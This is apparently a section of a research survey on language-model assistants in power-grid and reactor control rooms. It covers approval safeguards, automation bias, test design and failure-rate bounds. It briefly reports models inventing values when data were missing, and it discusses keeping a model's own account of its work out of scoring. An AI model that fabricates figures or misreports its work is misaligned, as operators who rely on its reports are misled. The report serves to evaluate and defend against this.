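| Right tool and inputs on routine tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| All tasks completed | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

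The result in the first row was almost certain, because the user had asked for the simulation or forecast in most of those 45 runs, and without the layer the software had no instruction to wait. The result confirms that the approval step came from the code, but it is weak evidence that the model would proceed after an operator refused.

Without the layer (second row), the tools' output fully supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the answers. The model received up to 12,000 characters of raw output per result and had to copy or calculate the figures itself. It also invented values when data were missing. When the researchers switched off only the summaries and the final check on numbers, 93.2% of the answers to numerical tasks were still fully supported. The much larger drop therefore came from removing all the protections together, and a designer who can't implement the full system could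 still get much of the benefit from part of it.

The 29.1% in the last row makes removing the layer look more harmful than it was. Many tasks counted as complete only if the software returned a structured warning or an approval request, which the version without the layer couldn't produce. Routine tasks are a fairer comparison, and their success rate fell by about half.

The version without a model failed 14 tasks, twelve of them because they needed two tools and its rules could choose only one per request. It gave acceptable answers on 48 of the 50 single-tool tasks (96%) and confused wind with solar on the other two. In the five-run experiment, the language model did about as well on those 50 tasks, choosing correctly in 239 of 250 runs (95.6%).

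All twelve two-tool tasks used the same tool sequence, which an engineer could have coded. But the benchmark generated its requests from templates, and fixed rules handle those much better than the phrasing of a tired dispatcher. A test with real operators' questions would show more clearly how much the model adds over fixed rules.

### Following the rules and giving good advice

The four rules limit what the software can do, and the assistant can follow all of them while giving a wrong or useless answer.

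The main model succeeded in 93.7% of its 590 runs, counting five ambiguous answers as failures. In eleven of the other 32 failures, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs. For example, it looked up the generation forecast when the operator had asked for the load forecast, or ran the power flow for the neighbouring hour. On the feeder, an operator who asked about hour 17 might receive the voltages for hour 16. Every number would come from the solver and have a valid source, but the operator could wrongly conclude that no action was necessary.

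The same problem affects approvals. In three of 60 runs, the model proposed a simulation with one line out of service when the operator had asked for one with two lines out. The software waited for approval, as the rule requires, but only someone who compared the proposal with the original request would have noticed that the second outage was missing.

A careful reader can tell from the display when an answer comes from the wrong source, because each answer lists the tool, its inputs and the time of every value. But no person took part in the benchmark; a test program played the operator and approved the proposals. Mylonas and colleagues plan an experiment in which operators work with and without the assistant, to measure how often people notice a wrong source. Until that is done, studies of other automated aids are the best guide.

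### Reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An operator might approve cutting power to a household with a dialysis machine because the planner recommended it, or overlook a low voltage because the planner didn't flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Labelling data is very different from running a grid, but designers can easily act on the finding. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, the operator has a reason to approve.

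Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in the outcome. The bias was weaker or absent where experts did realistic work, which is encouraging for control rooms. However, there are few studies, and an expert who has approved a thousand good plans may read the next one less carefully than a participant in an experiment would.

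The experiments closest to control-room conditions used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) divided 47 participants into groups with and without AI support. The AI recommended specific actions when the plant behaved abnormally. It combined a probability model built from expert knowledge with a program that had learned by trial and error, and was not a language model. The support improved performance and reduced workload.

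The effect on situation awareness (how well operators understand the state of the plant) is less clear. Abbas and colleagues report that it improved in the scenarios they tested, but warn that it could fall and that operators could come to depend on the system. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), which tested support based on similar methods, found the same benefits and warns that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the guidance. Either effect is plausible, since good advice can free operators to monitor the rest of the plant or remove their need to monitor it.

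*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems 92 participants had while using a formaldehyde simulator. Each trained for an hour and then had an hour to deal with three faults, using one of four interfaces. The most advanced interface offered AI advice alongside the usual written procedures.

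Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others skipped important steps or forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion. Some tried to follow the AI and the written procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues don't count how often each problem occurred, and most participants were students, so these observations are more useful for designing a screen than for predicting error rates. The observations suggest that the feeder's approval screen should name the procedure each command belongs to, so the operator doesn't have to reconcile two sets of instructions.

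One participant mistakenly pressed the emergency shutdown button instead of the button to close a window, because both were blue. The "approve" and "refuse" buttons should look different and be far apart.

### Taking over when automation fails

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that compared automation that only gives warnings with automation that acts. The researchers trained 204 students to keep aircraft apart in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve on their own.

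The students who only received warnings resolved the missed conflicts faster than those with full automation. Both groups had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off and watch for missed conflicts, but the students who received warnings also had to judge each highlighted pair themselves, which may have kept them more aware of the traffic. The result supports having the operator take part in planning instead of supervising a planner that acts alone. An approval screen falls between warnings and full automation. If the operator clicks through it without reading, it probably has much the same drawback as full automation.

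Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported a higher workload or more fatigue than was usual for them. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual. In Griffiths and colleagues' previous experiment, higher trust slowed people down and workload made no difference. Because the results differed between experiments, it would be premature to build a system that changes its level of automation according to how much an operator trusts it that day.

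The software in this experiment was right 80% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research in which aids with a reliability below about 70 to 75% could leave people worse off than having no aid. The Greek assistant's 93.7% is well above that range, but the figures come from different tasks. A more reliable assistant also gives operators less practice at noticing mistakes. An operator who reviews 100 proposals a month would see about five bad ones a month if one in 20 were wrong, but only about one a year if one in 1,000 were wrong. With errors that rare, the operator might well have stopped looking for them.

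Giving operators more time to decide may not solve this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that research on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, and that the effect may depend on the task. Operators still need enough time to read the screen, but a utility shouldn't assume that a longer deadline will improve their decisions.

### Workload and skill

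Approvals also add work, sometimes to jobs that are already stressful. According to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, about 45% of employees in Germany's energy supply sector report that their stress has increased over the past two years. The same paper notes that there is still no standard way to evaluate the assistance systems that control-room staff use.

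Too little automation can also burden operators. In the *Thermal Dispatch Operator Study* (2024), from a US nuclear research programme, operators had to adjust valves manually to move a simulated plant into a different operating mode. The adjustments and the monitoring they required took so much work that the control room would have needed an additional operator every day. Requiring a separate approval for each of forty customers on the feeder could have a similar effect.

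Language models may reduce the effort of finding information, which is what most operators would first use them for. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model chat assistant or an ordinary dashboard to complete three manufacturing tasks of increasing difficulty. The chat group reported a lower workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Participants did not prefer the chat assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

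This is probably because a dashboard keeps many values in view, while a chat gives one answer at a time. An operator at hour 17 has to compare four branches, several hours and a list of customers, which is harder in a chat. The planner could answer questions in words, but the approval screen should be a table or chart that stays visible.

Loss of skill is harder to study because it could take months or years to appear. Griffiths and colleagues tested each student in three half-hour sessions, and Amazu and colleagues for two hours, so neither experiment could detect it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* raises the same concern about doctors, arguing that a fluent recommendation, particularly from a language model, makes people less likely to work out an alternative for themselves. Section 6 proposes that operators work some days without the model. A utility could gather its own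 evidence by recording how well they plan on those days and comparing the results from year to year.

A procedure from a military study could make such training more useful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants classified an aircraft, then received a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In a training simulator, feeder operators could write down their own plan before seeing the model's. The trainer could then see who had abandoned a good plan for a bad one, and the operators would practice planning.

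Students are an imperfect substitute for dispatchers in all this research. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and notes that experienced users tend to trust AI less at first. Experiments with students may therefore overstate how readily experienced dispatchers would follow a planner's advice, but they could be a good guide to how new staff would behave.

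### Language models in use at grid operators

The clearest example of regular use comes from the California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes CAISO's system in an account of a panel at a 2026 meeting of the IEEE's power engineering society. Khuhro, who wrote the account, is a senior vice president at OATI, which sells the system, so his figures are a vendor's claims, although a CAISO representative presented the work.

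Every day, power plants and transmission owners send CAISO more than 700 new requests to take equipment out of service. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. OATI's software, AI Genie, examines more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, flags anomalies and prepares a report for the morning. Other agents in the system answer questions about procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages during the day. Some agents start automatically in response to events, but the reviewers make the final decisions.

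This use fits the criteria in section 2 well because the requests contain free text, the deadlines are mostly long, and a person reviews the result. The reported benefits are harder to assess. Eight minutes is the software's running time, and Khuhro doesn't state how many of the 40 hours the reviewers now save. He also doesn't give rates of false alarms or missed problems.

Missed problems matter most here. When someone asked how to test for them, the panel recommended comparing the AI with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But reviewers who concentrate on the flagged requests will spend less time on the unflagged ones, where any missed problem would be. CAISO could estimate how many problems the AI misses by having staff review a random sample of unflagged requests in full.

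The panel's other speakers described work at an earlier stage. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. In his laboratory's design, agents read grid data in a standard format, call conventional power-flow solvers and can repeat a contingency analysis to test their own recommendation. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute presented a joint programme with utilities and vendors to develop control-room tools. The tools include models that run on a utility's own computers when it can't accept an outside connection.

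The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) shows its alarm tool, SEA-IT, running on a local model and describes AI's role as assisting the operator. His slides contain no test results. The obstacles he lists include utilities' reluctance to use cloud services and a lack of training data, because confidentiality agreements protect grid data.

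Mylonas and colleagues also compared their assistant with published descriptions of eGridGPT. In those descriptions, eGridGPT validates the model's output on a simulated grid and includes human review, but they found no description of code that blocks an action until someone approves it. An operator's approval is a much weaker safeguard if the software can act without it.

NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* also describes agents that prepare and run planning studies, with experts responsible for checking the assumptions and approving decisions. Argonne National Laboratory presents GridMind, the study assistant from section 3, in much the same role. The laboratory's public account of Jin and colleagues' work reports consistently correct results across models, but the results of the published tests in section 3 were less consistent.

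### Nuclear plants and laboratory reactors

Nuclear operators have so far used language software mainly for support work. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) lists document classification, anomaly detection, predictive maintenance and answering questions about plant data as examples. The paper tests models on the exam that US reactor operators must take, with the same 80% pass mark. A pass would show that a model has much of the required knowledge, but human candidates must also demonstrate their skills in a simulator and on the plant.

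*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) used GPT-4o to advise an operator starting up a laboratory rig that imitates part of a reactor's cooling system. The model detected impossible sensor readings, such as negative flow rates, and warned the operator. The researchers conclude that the model can improve operators' decisions, but they demonstrated only one procedure, which is weak evidence for that. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) describes an agent that executes commands itself, though only in a simulator. In one test, it had to correct an abnormal boron concentration, which affects how fast the nuclear reaction runs.

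The table compares the systems by what the AI is allowed to do. Most of the examples are American, and they don't show how far Chinese grid companies or water and rail operators have gone.

| System | Stage | Role of the AI | Who reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Genie at CAISO | Regular use for outage reviews | Searches records, monitors and advises | Vendor and customer |
| Pacific Northwest's grid agents | Research design | Call solvers and recommend actions | None reported on the panel |
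| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Research project | Advise on alarms and operation | None in Choi's slides |
| NLR's planning agents | In development | Run simulations and summarise them | None on NLR's project page |
| GridMind | Tested on standard networks | Calls solvers and advises | Developers |
| Greek grid assistant | Prototype with real grid data | Calls tools, some only after approval | Developers, with public code |
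| GPT-4o on the reactor rig | Laboratory test | Advises | Developers |
| Reactor agent | Simulator test | Executes commands | Developers |

Only the reactor agent acts on its own, and it does not control a real reactor. None of these results comes from an independent evaluator. The Greek assistant is the easiest to check because other researchers can run its code and benchmark on their own network, although the original measurements are available only on request.

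*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded network and leaves the choice and the switching to them. The paper recommends adding such support gradually so that operators can learn how far to trust it. Although GridOptions is not evidence about language models, it is a useful precedent for a feeder planner, which could start by showing two or three plans, one of them from coded search, with their predicted effects. Operators would then have to compare the plans and choose, which takes more thought than approving a single recommendation.

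## Testing whether the hybrid reduces failure

Before installing a planner, a utility should find out whether the feeder would fail less often with it. The engineers first have to define failure. A day could count as a failure if the import stays above 1.1 MW, if any voltage stays below 0.95 pu, or if a protected household loses supply. The first two conditions matter because a physical check that refused every command would never release a dangerous one, but it would not prevent the hour-17 overload.

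### Four arrangements on the same days

The engineers would then run four arrangements through the same simulated days, with the same weather, loads and customers:

1. The model alone writes the list of customers and reductions, and software sends the requests as written.
2. In the hybrid, the model declares a policy, the executor builds the schedule and the physical check tests it.
3. Under a fixed policy, the same executor and check use settings that engineers chose beforehand, without a model.
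4. In present practice, a dispatcher uses the utility's existing software and procedures.

Suppose over 1,000 days the model alone fails on 200, the hybrid on 20, the fixed policy on 20 and present practice on 30. The hybrid does no better than the fixed policy, so the executor and the check account for its whole improvement over the model alone, and the utility could switch off the model without having more failures. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the hybrid fails 90% less often than the model alone.

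Comparing the hybrid with the fixed policy therefore measures what the model adds, while comparing it with present practice shows whether the installation is worthwhile. Here the hybrid and the fixed policy alone would each cut failures by a third, and the fixed policy would probably cost less.

Using the same days for every arrangement also lets the engineers compare results day by day. Suppose that over 1,000 days, the hybrid succeeded on 8 days when the fixed policy failed, and failed on 2 days when the fixed policy succeeded. The other 990 days don't help show which is better, because both had the same result. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would still occur about 11% of the time, so even 1,000 days might not be enough to tell them apart.

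For a fair comparison, engineers should also choose the fixed policy's settings on a separate set of days, as they would before a real installation. If the model reads letters and contracts, the fixed policy should receive the exclusions that a clerk typed in from the same documents.

### What the main studies compared

No study in the table below ran all four arrangements. Earlier sections mentioned all of these studies except *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gave language models and simple scripts the same tools for finding a network's worst failures.

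| Study | Model alone | Model with code | Fixed policy with the same code | Present practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Curtò and de Zarzà, feeder | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mylonas and colleagues, Greek control-room assistant | Yes, with tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mylonas and colleagues, search for the worst failures | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rojas and colleagues, vehicle charging | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
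| Rojas and colleagues, power flow and network repair | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rafy, physical check | Random source instead | Random source instead | No | No |
| Xia, solar export requests | Yes, with tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Grid-Agent | No | Yes | No | No |

The most serious gap is the last column, which is empty because no study compared its system with working operators or a utility's existing procedure. The solver that scheduled vehicle charging directly comes closest to present practice.

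The search for the worst failures shows how much we can learn from a fixed-policy arm. The test network had 39 nodes and 46 lines and transformers. Each agent had to find the pairs of these lines and transformers whose simultaneous loss would overload the rest most severely. It could run exact simulations of only 80 of the 1,035 pairs before reporting the 20 it considered worst. A hidden program that had already calculated all 1,035 scored each agent by the share of the true worst 20 that the agent had both simulated and reported, averaged over eight versions of the network's loads and generation.

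GPT-5.5 scored 30.0%, above the 7.9% for random choice but well below the 51.9% for a script that tested the pairs carrying the heaviest load before the outage. GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced the same ranking, so it could have matched the script by simulating the first 80 pairs on the list.

The smaller models did much worse. Qwen3.5 scored 8.1%, the same as a script that followed one of the other ranking tools. Command-R simulated 13.1% of the worst pairs but received credit for only 1.9%, because it submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the four models tried to reduce the damage, whereas one script adjusted the generators and lowered the severity of the worst 20 cases by 7.7%.

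The scripts' results also varied widely, which strengthens the case for GPT-5.5. A ranking based on estimated flows after the outage scored 8.1%, about the same as chance, even though it sounds more sophisticated than one based on existing load. A mixture of three rankings scored 22.5%. An engineer choosing a script in advance could easily have picked one that GPT-5.5 would beat. But GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight cases, compared with about 2 for the best script, so a control room would have to plan for cases where it performs poorly.

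In the other tests with both a hybrid and a fixed policy, how much the model helped depended on the task. Fixed search beat the model's full declarations on the feeder, and the charging agent only matched the solver. The clearest gain came from the Greek assistant, which had to interpret natural-language requests and completed 15 percentage points more of the routine tasks than fixed rules did (95% interval about 9 to 22 points).

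### A fault that left the declared method intact

All these comparisons depend on how the tester measures success. In experiment E5 of the feeder benchmark, de Curtò and de Zarzà inserted a fault to see which measurements would reveal it. They ran the sequential executor on the same five random days as in the main comparison. At each planning decision, the faulty code could replace chosen customers with others whose reductions do little for the voltage, and shrink the requested reductions to 60% of their proper size. They raised the probability of the fault from 0 to 1.

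The choice of customers matters because a kilowatt saved at the far end of the line improves the voltage more than one saved near the substation, as on the ten-node line in section 3. A planner that chooses customers near the substation can therefore get much less voltage improvement from the same total reduction.

| Measure | No fault | Fault at every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Executed method matches the declared one | Always | Always |
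| Overlap between declared and actual targets | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Chosen customers' leverage on the voltage | 0.975 | 0.664 |
| Total voltage shortfall | 0.0493 pu | 0.1322 pu |
| Cost J | 1,550 | 2,467 |

The first row shows why checking the method is not enough. The researchers fixed the declared method as sequential, without asking a language model to choose, and the sequential executor ran every time. But the voltage shortfall still rose to 2.68 times its original value.

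Comparing the customer lists would have given a fairly mild warning. The overlap is the number of customers on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of nine names with eight in common have an overlap of 0.80. At 4,000 points per unit, the extra voltage shortfall accounts for about 332 of the 917 points added to J. Most of the rest presumably came from energy over the import cap, since smaller requests should have reduced the curtailment penalty.

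The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment covered only five days. The increase in voltage shortfall had a p-value of 0.0041 before correction for 17 tests and 0.058 after, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The loss of leverage remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0034. The experiment also changed the customers and the size of the requests together, so it can't show which change did more harm. Since the researchers inserted the fault themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often a language model would cause a similar one.

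Code that compared every customer and kilowatt with the declaration would have caught this fault, but not the problem in section 4, where the executor correctly carried out a poor declaration. Measuring the resulting flows and voltages reveals mistakes in both the policy and the code that carries it out.

### A scorer with different equations and data

The tester needs a physical model independent of the controller, because two programs with the same equations will make the same mistake. If the controller and the scorer both used the voltage shortcut from section 3, the test would record a success on the ten-node line even though its end voltage is below the floor.

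Checks vary in how independent they are of the system they test. In E5, the power-flow code was separate from the planner and the executor, which was enough to expose the fault. But it used the same simplified equations as the search executor, so it would be a weaker test of that executor. Rafy's result of no unsafe releases in 500 trials is even weaker evidence of safety, because the same model made the decisions and labelled them.

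For the feeder, the scorer should run a full power flow and hold the "true" network data, while the controller receives records with the usual mistakes. If possible, a different team should write the scorer. The scorer also needs the list of protected households, since a power flow would show the loss of a dialysis machine only as a small drop in load.

Scoring should exclude the model's account of what it did, so that a persuasive explanation can't earn credit for an impossible schedule. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) stores each agent's explanation for later analysis but leaves it out of the score. Its evaluator recalculates the engineering quantities from the submitted solution and lists any limits the solution breaks.

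### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule from section 2 comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The Greek assistant broke none of its rules in 1,416 runs with four models, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.21% on its rate of violations.

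That figure is too optimistic for at least two reasons. First, the software could break some rules in only some of the runs. For example, only 180 runs involved a tool that required approval, so only in those could the software run a tool without it. The upper bound for that rule is about 1.65%, eight times as high.

The second is repetition, which Mylonas and colleagues themselves warn about. The 1,416 runs contained only 118 different tasks, each run three times with each of four models. If the runs of one task have a correlation ρ and there are m runs per task, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

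n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 12 runs per task (m = 12) and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,416 runs are equivalent to about 218 independent runs, and the bound rises to 1.4%. If every run of a task ended the same way, they would be equivalent to 118, and the bound would be 2.5%. The attacks came from only twelve families. Even if those families were a random sample of possible attacks, success against all twelve would be consistent with failure against up to 22% of new families, and a real attacker would look for families that the testers had missed.

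Engineers can check a rule such as "no approval, no execution" by reading the code that enforces it as well as by testing it, so the number of test runs matters most for the model's own choices.

Comparing the hybrid with a fixed policy takes many trials when failures are rare. If the fixed policy fails on 2% of days and the hybrid on 1%, each would need about 2,300 days of separate testing to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both on the same days can reduce that number. Engineers can also include many more heatwaves and equipment faults than a normal year contains, then weight the results by how often such days occur.

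### The rates that safety functions must meet

The limits in IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard from section 2, illustrate how far such tests fall short. The standard limits the probability of failure per demand for protective functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the rate of failure per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. The table shows the highest permitted rate at each safety integrity level, and how much failure-free testing would demonstrate it with 95% confidence.

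| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, at most | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

If the Greek assistant's 1,416 runs were independent, they would reach the per-demand figure for level 2 but not for level 3. If they were equivalent to only 118 independent trials, they would reach level 1. Neither result would certify the assistant, because IEC 61508 applies these rates to random hardware faults and controls software errors mainly through requirements on how engineers specify, write and verify the program. The assistant's benchmark also did not measure dangerous failures on a grid.

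A planner that runs every hour produces 8,760 plans a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the physical check has to stop almost nine dangerous plans a year. That is well above the once-a-year limit for the easier column, so the hourly column applies. An unreliable planner can therefore make the requirements on the code around it much stricter.

Running a hundred feeders at once would accumulate 34 years of operation in about four months. But those feeders might all have the same mild summer, and changing the model would restart the count. It is far more practical to give the protective function to simple equipment with an established record and keep the language model out of it.

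### From simulation to limited control

Even a good simulation leaves out delays, faulty sensors and equipment that responds imperfectly. The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real controllers to a computer that simulates the feeder in real time. The controllers receive simulated voltages as if they came from sensors, and their commands change the simulated network. If a breaker takes a second longer than expected or a message arrives twice, any resulting failure doesn't affect customers.

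De Curtò and de Zarzà list this kind of test among the steps needed for stronger claims about their planner. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) says the same about its temperature controller, which has been tested only on simulated benchmarks. It also calls for measuring the slowest responses on the intended hardware instead of relying on the average, which can hide occasional very slow answers like those in section 6.

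In shadow operation, the planner receives live data and writes its plans, but nothing carries them out. Engineers learn how it handles missing measurements and real crew notes and customer records. They can also run the fixed policy in shadow and compare both with what the dispatcher did.

Shadow operation can't show how customers would have responded to a request that nobody sent, so the engineers still have to simulate the outcome. It also produces useful cases slowly. If the feeder comes close to an overload on 20 days each summer, one summer without a bad plan gives an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate for those days. Replaying difficult days from past years would help if the planner receives only the information available at the time.

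Limited control could begin with one branch, small reductions and an operator who approves each plan. The utility could choose at random each week whether to run the hybrid or the fixed policy. Weekly assignment is better than daily because customers who cut back on Monday may be less willing to do so on Tuesday, and a daily comparison would attribute that to Tuesday's policy. The model should never control the live feeder alone, since simulation can test that arrangement without risk to anyone.

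Before it sees the results, the utility should set the conditions for moving to the next stage. It might require the hybrid to do no worse than the fixed policy on total failures, with no protected household on any list. It should also decide what would send the planner back a stage, such as a new model version or an unexplained command. Without these rules, a manager who has already paid for the system may find a reason to continue even if the results are poor.

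### Evidence from the field

Building climate control is the nearest field in which language models have been used on real equipment, and the evidence there is still thin. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged none ready for adoption now and 63 suitable only for research.

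A high benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a new site. In one example from the review, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but other types of equipment, such as chillers, still needed separate fine-tuning. A feeder planner tested on one network could have the same difficulty on the next.

In one trial, a model set the air conditioning in a real office using sensor readings, heat maps and occupants' comments. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that energy use fell by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%, compared with the baseline. The trial doesn't show whether a simple coded rule using the same comments could have done as well. Mistakes in an office are also easy to correct, because people who feel cold can complain and somebody can change the setting.

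Google's data-centre cooling is an older example of a learned controller working within external limits. In 2018, the company announced that neural networks, though not language models, were choosing cooling settings every five minutes. The local control system checked each setting against safety limits before applying it, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30% compared with earlier operation. The language-model studies lack such a comparison, but Google's result is self-reported and measures energy use rather than failures.

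*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared two controllers more directly, in a month-long test in a home. One learned from experience and the other planned with a model of the building. They achieved similar energy savings, about 20.9% for the learned controller. Both chose only the target temperature, and the manufacturer's own controller ran the heat pump. The researchers also found differences between how the controllers represented the system and how the equipment carried out their settings. They suggest modelling the thermostat as a separate layer, a need that could easily have been missed in a simulation without the real thermostat.

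Incident records can't yet make up for the small size of these trials. If no utility had reported an accident caused by a language model's decision, that would be weak evidence of safety, because few such systems have run for long and most of those in section 7 only advise. Utilities also have reasons not to publish mistakes that did no visible damage. When an operator has approved a bad plan, investigators may list the cause as human error without mentioning that a model produced the plan.

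Near misses would provide useful data much sooner than accidents. For every plan that the check or an operator rejects, the utility could record the model version, the input data, the declaration and the reason for rejection. Engineers could also insert faults like the one in E5 into the shadow system, without telling the reviewers which plans contain them, and count how many the check and the reviewers miss.
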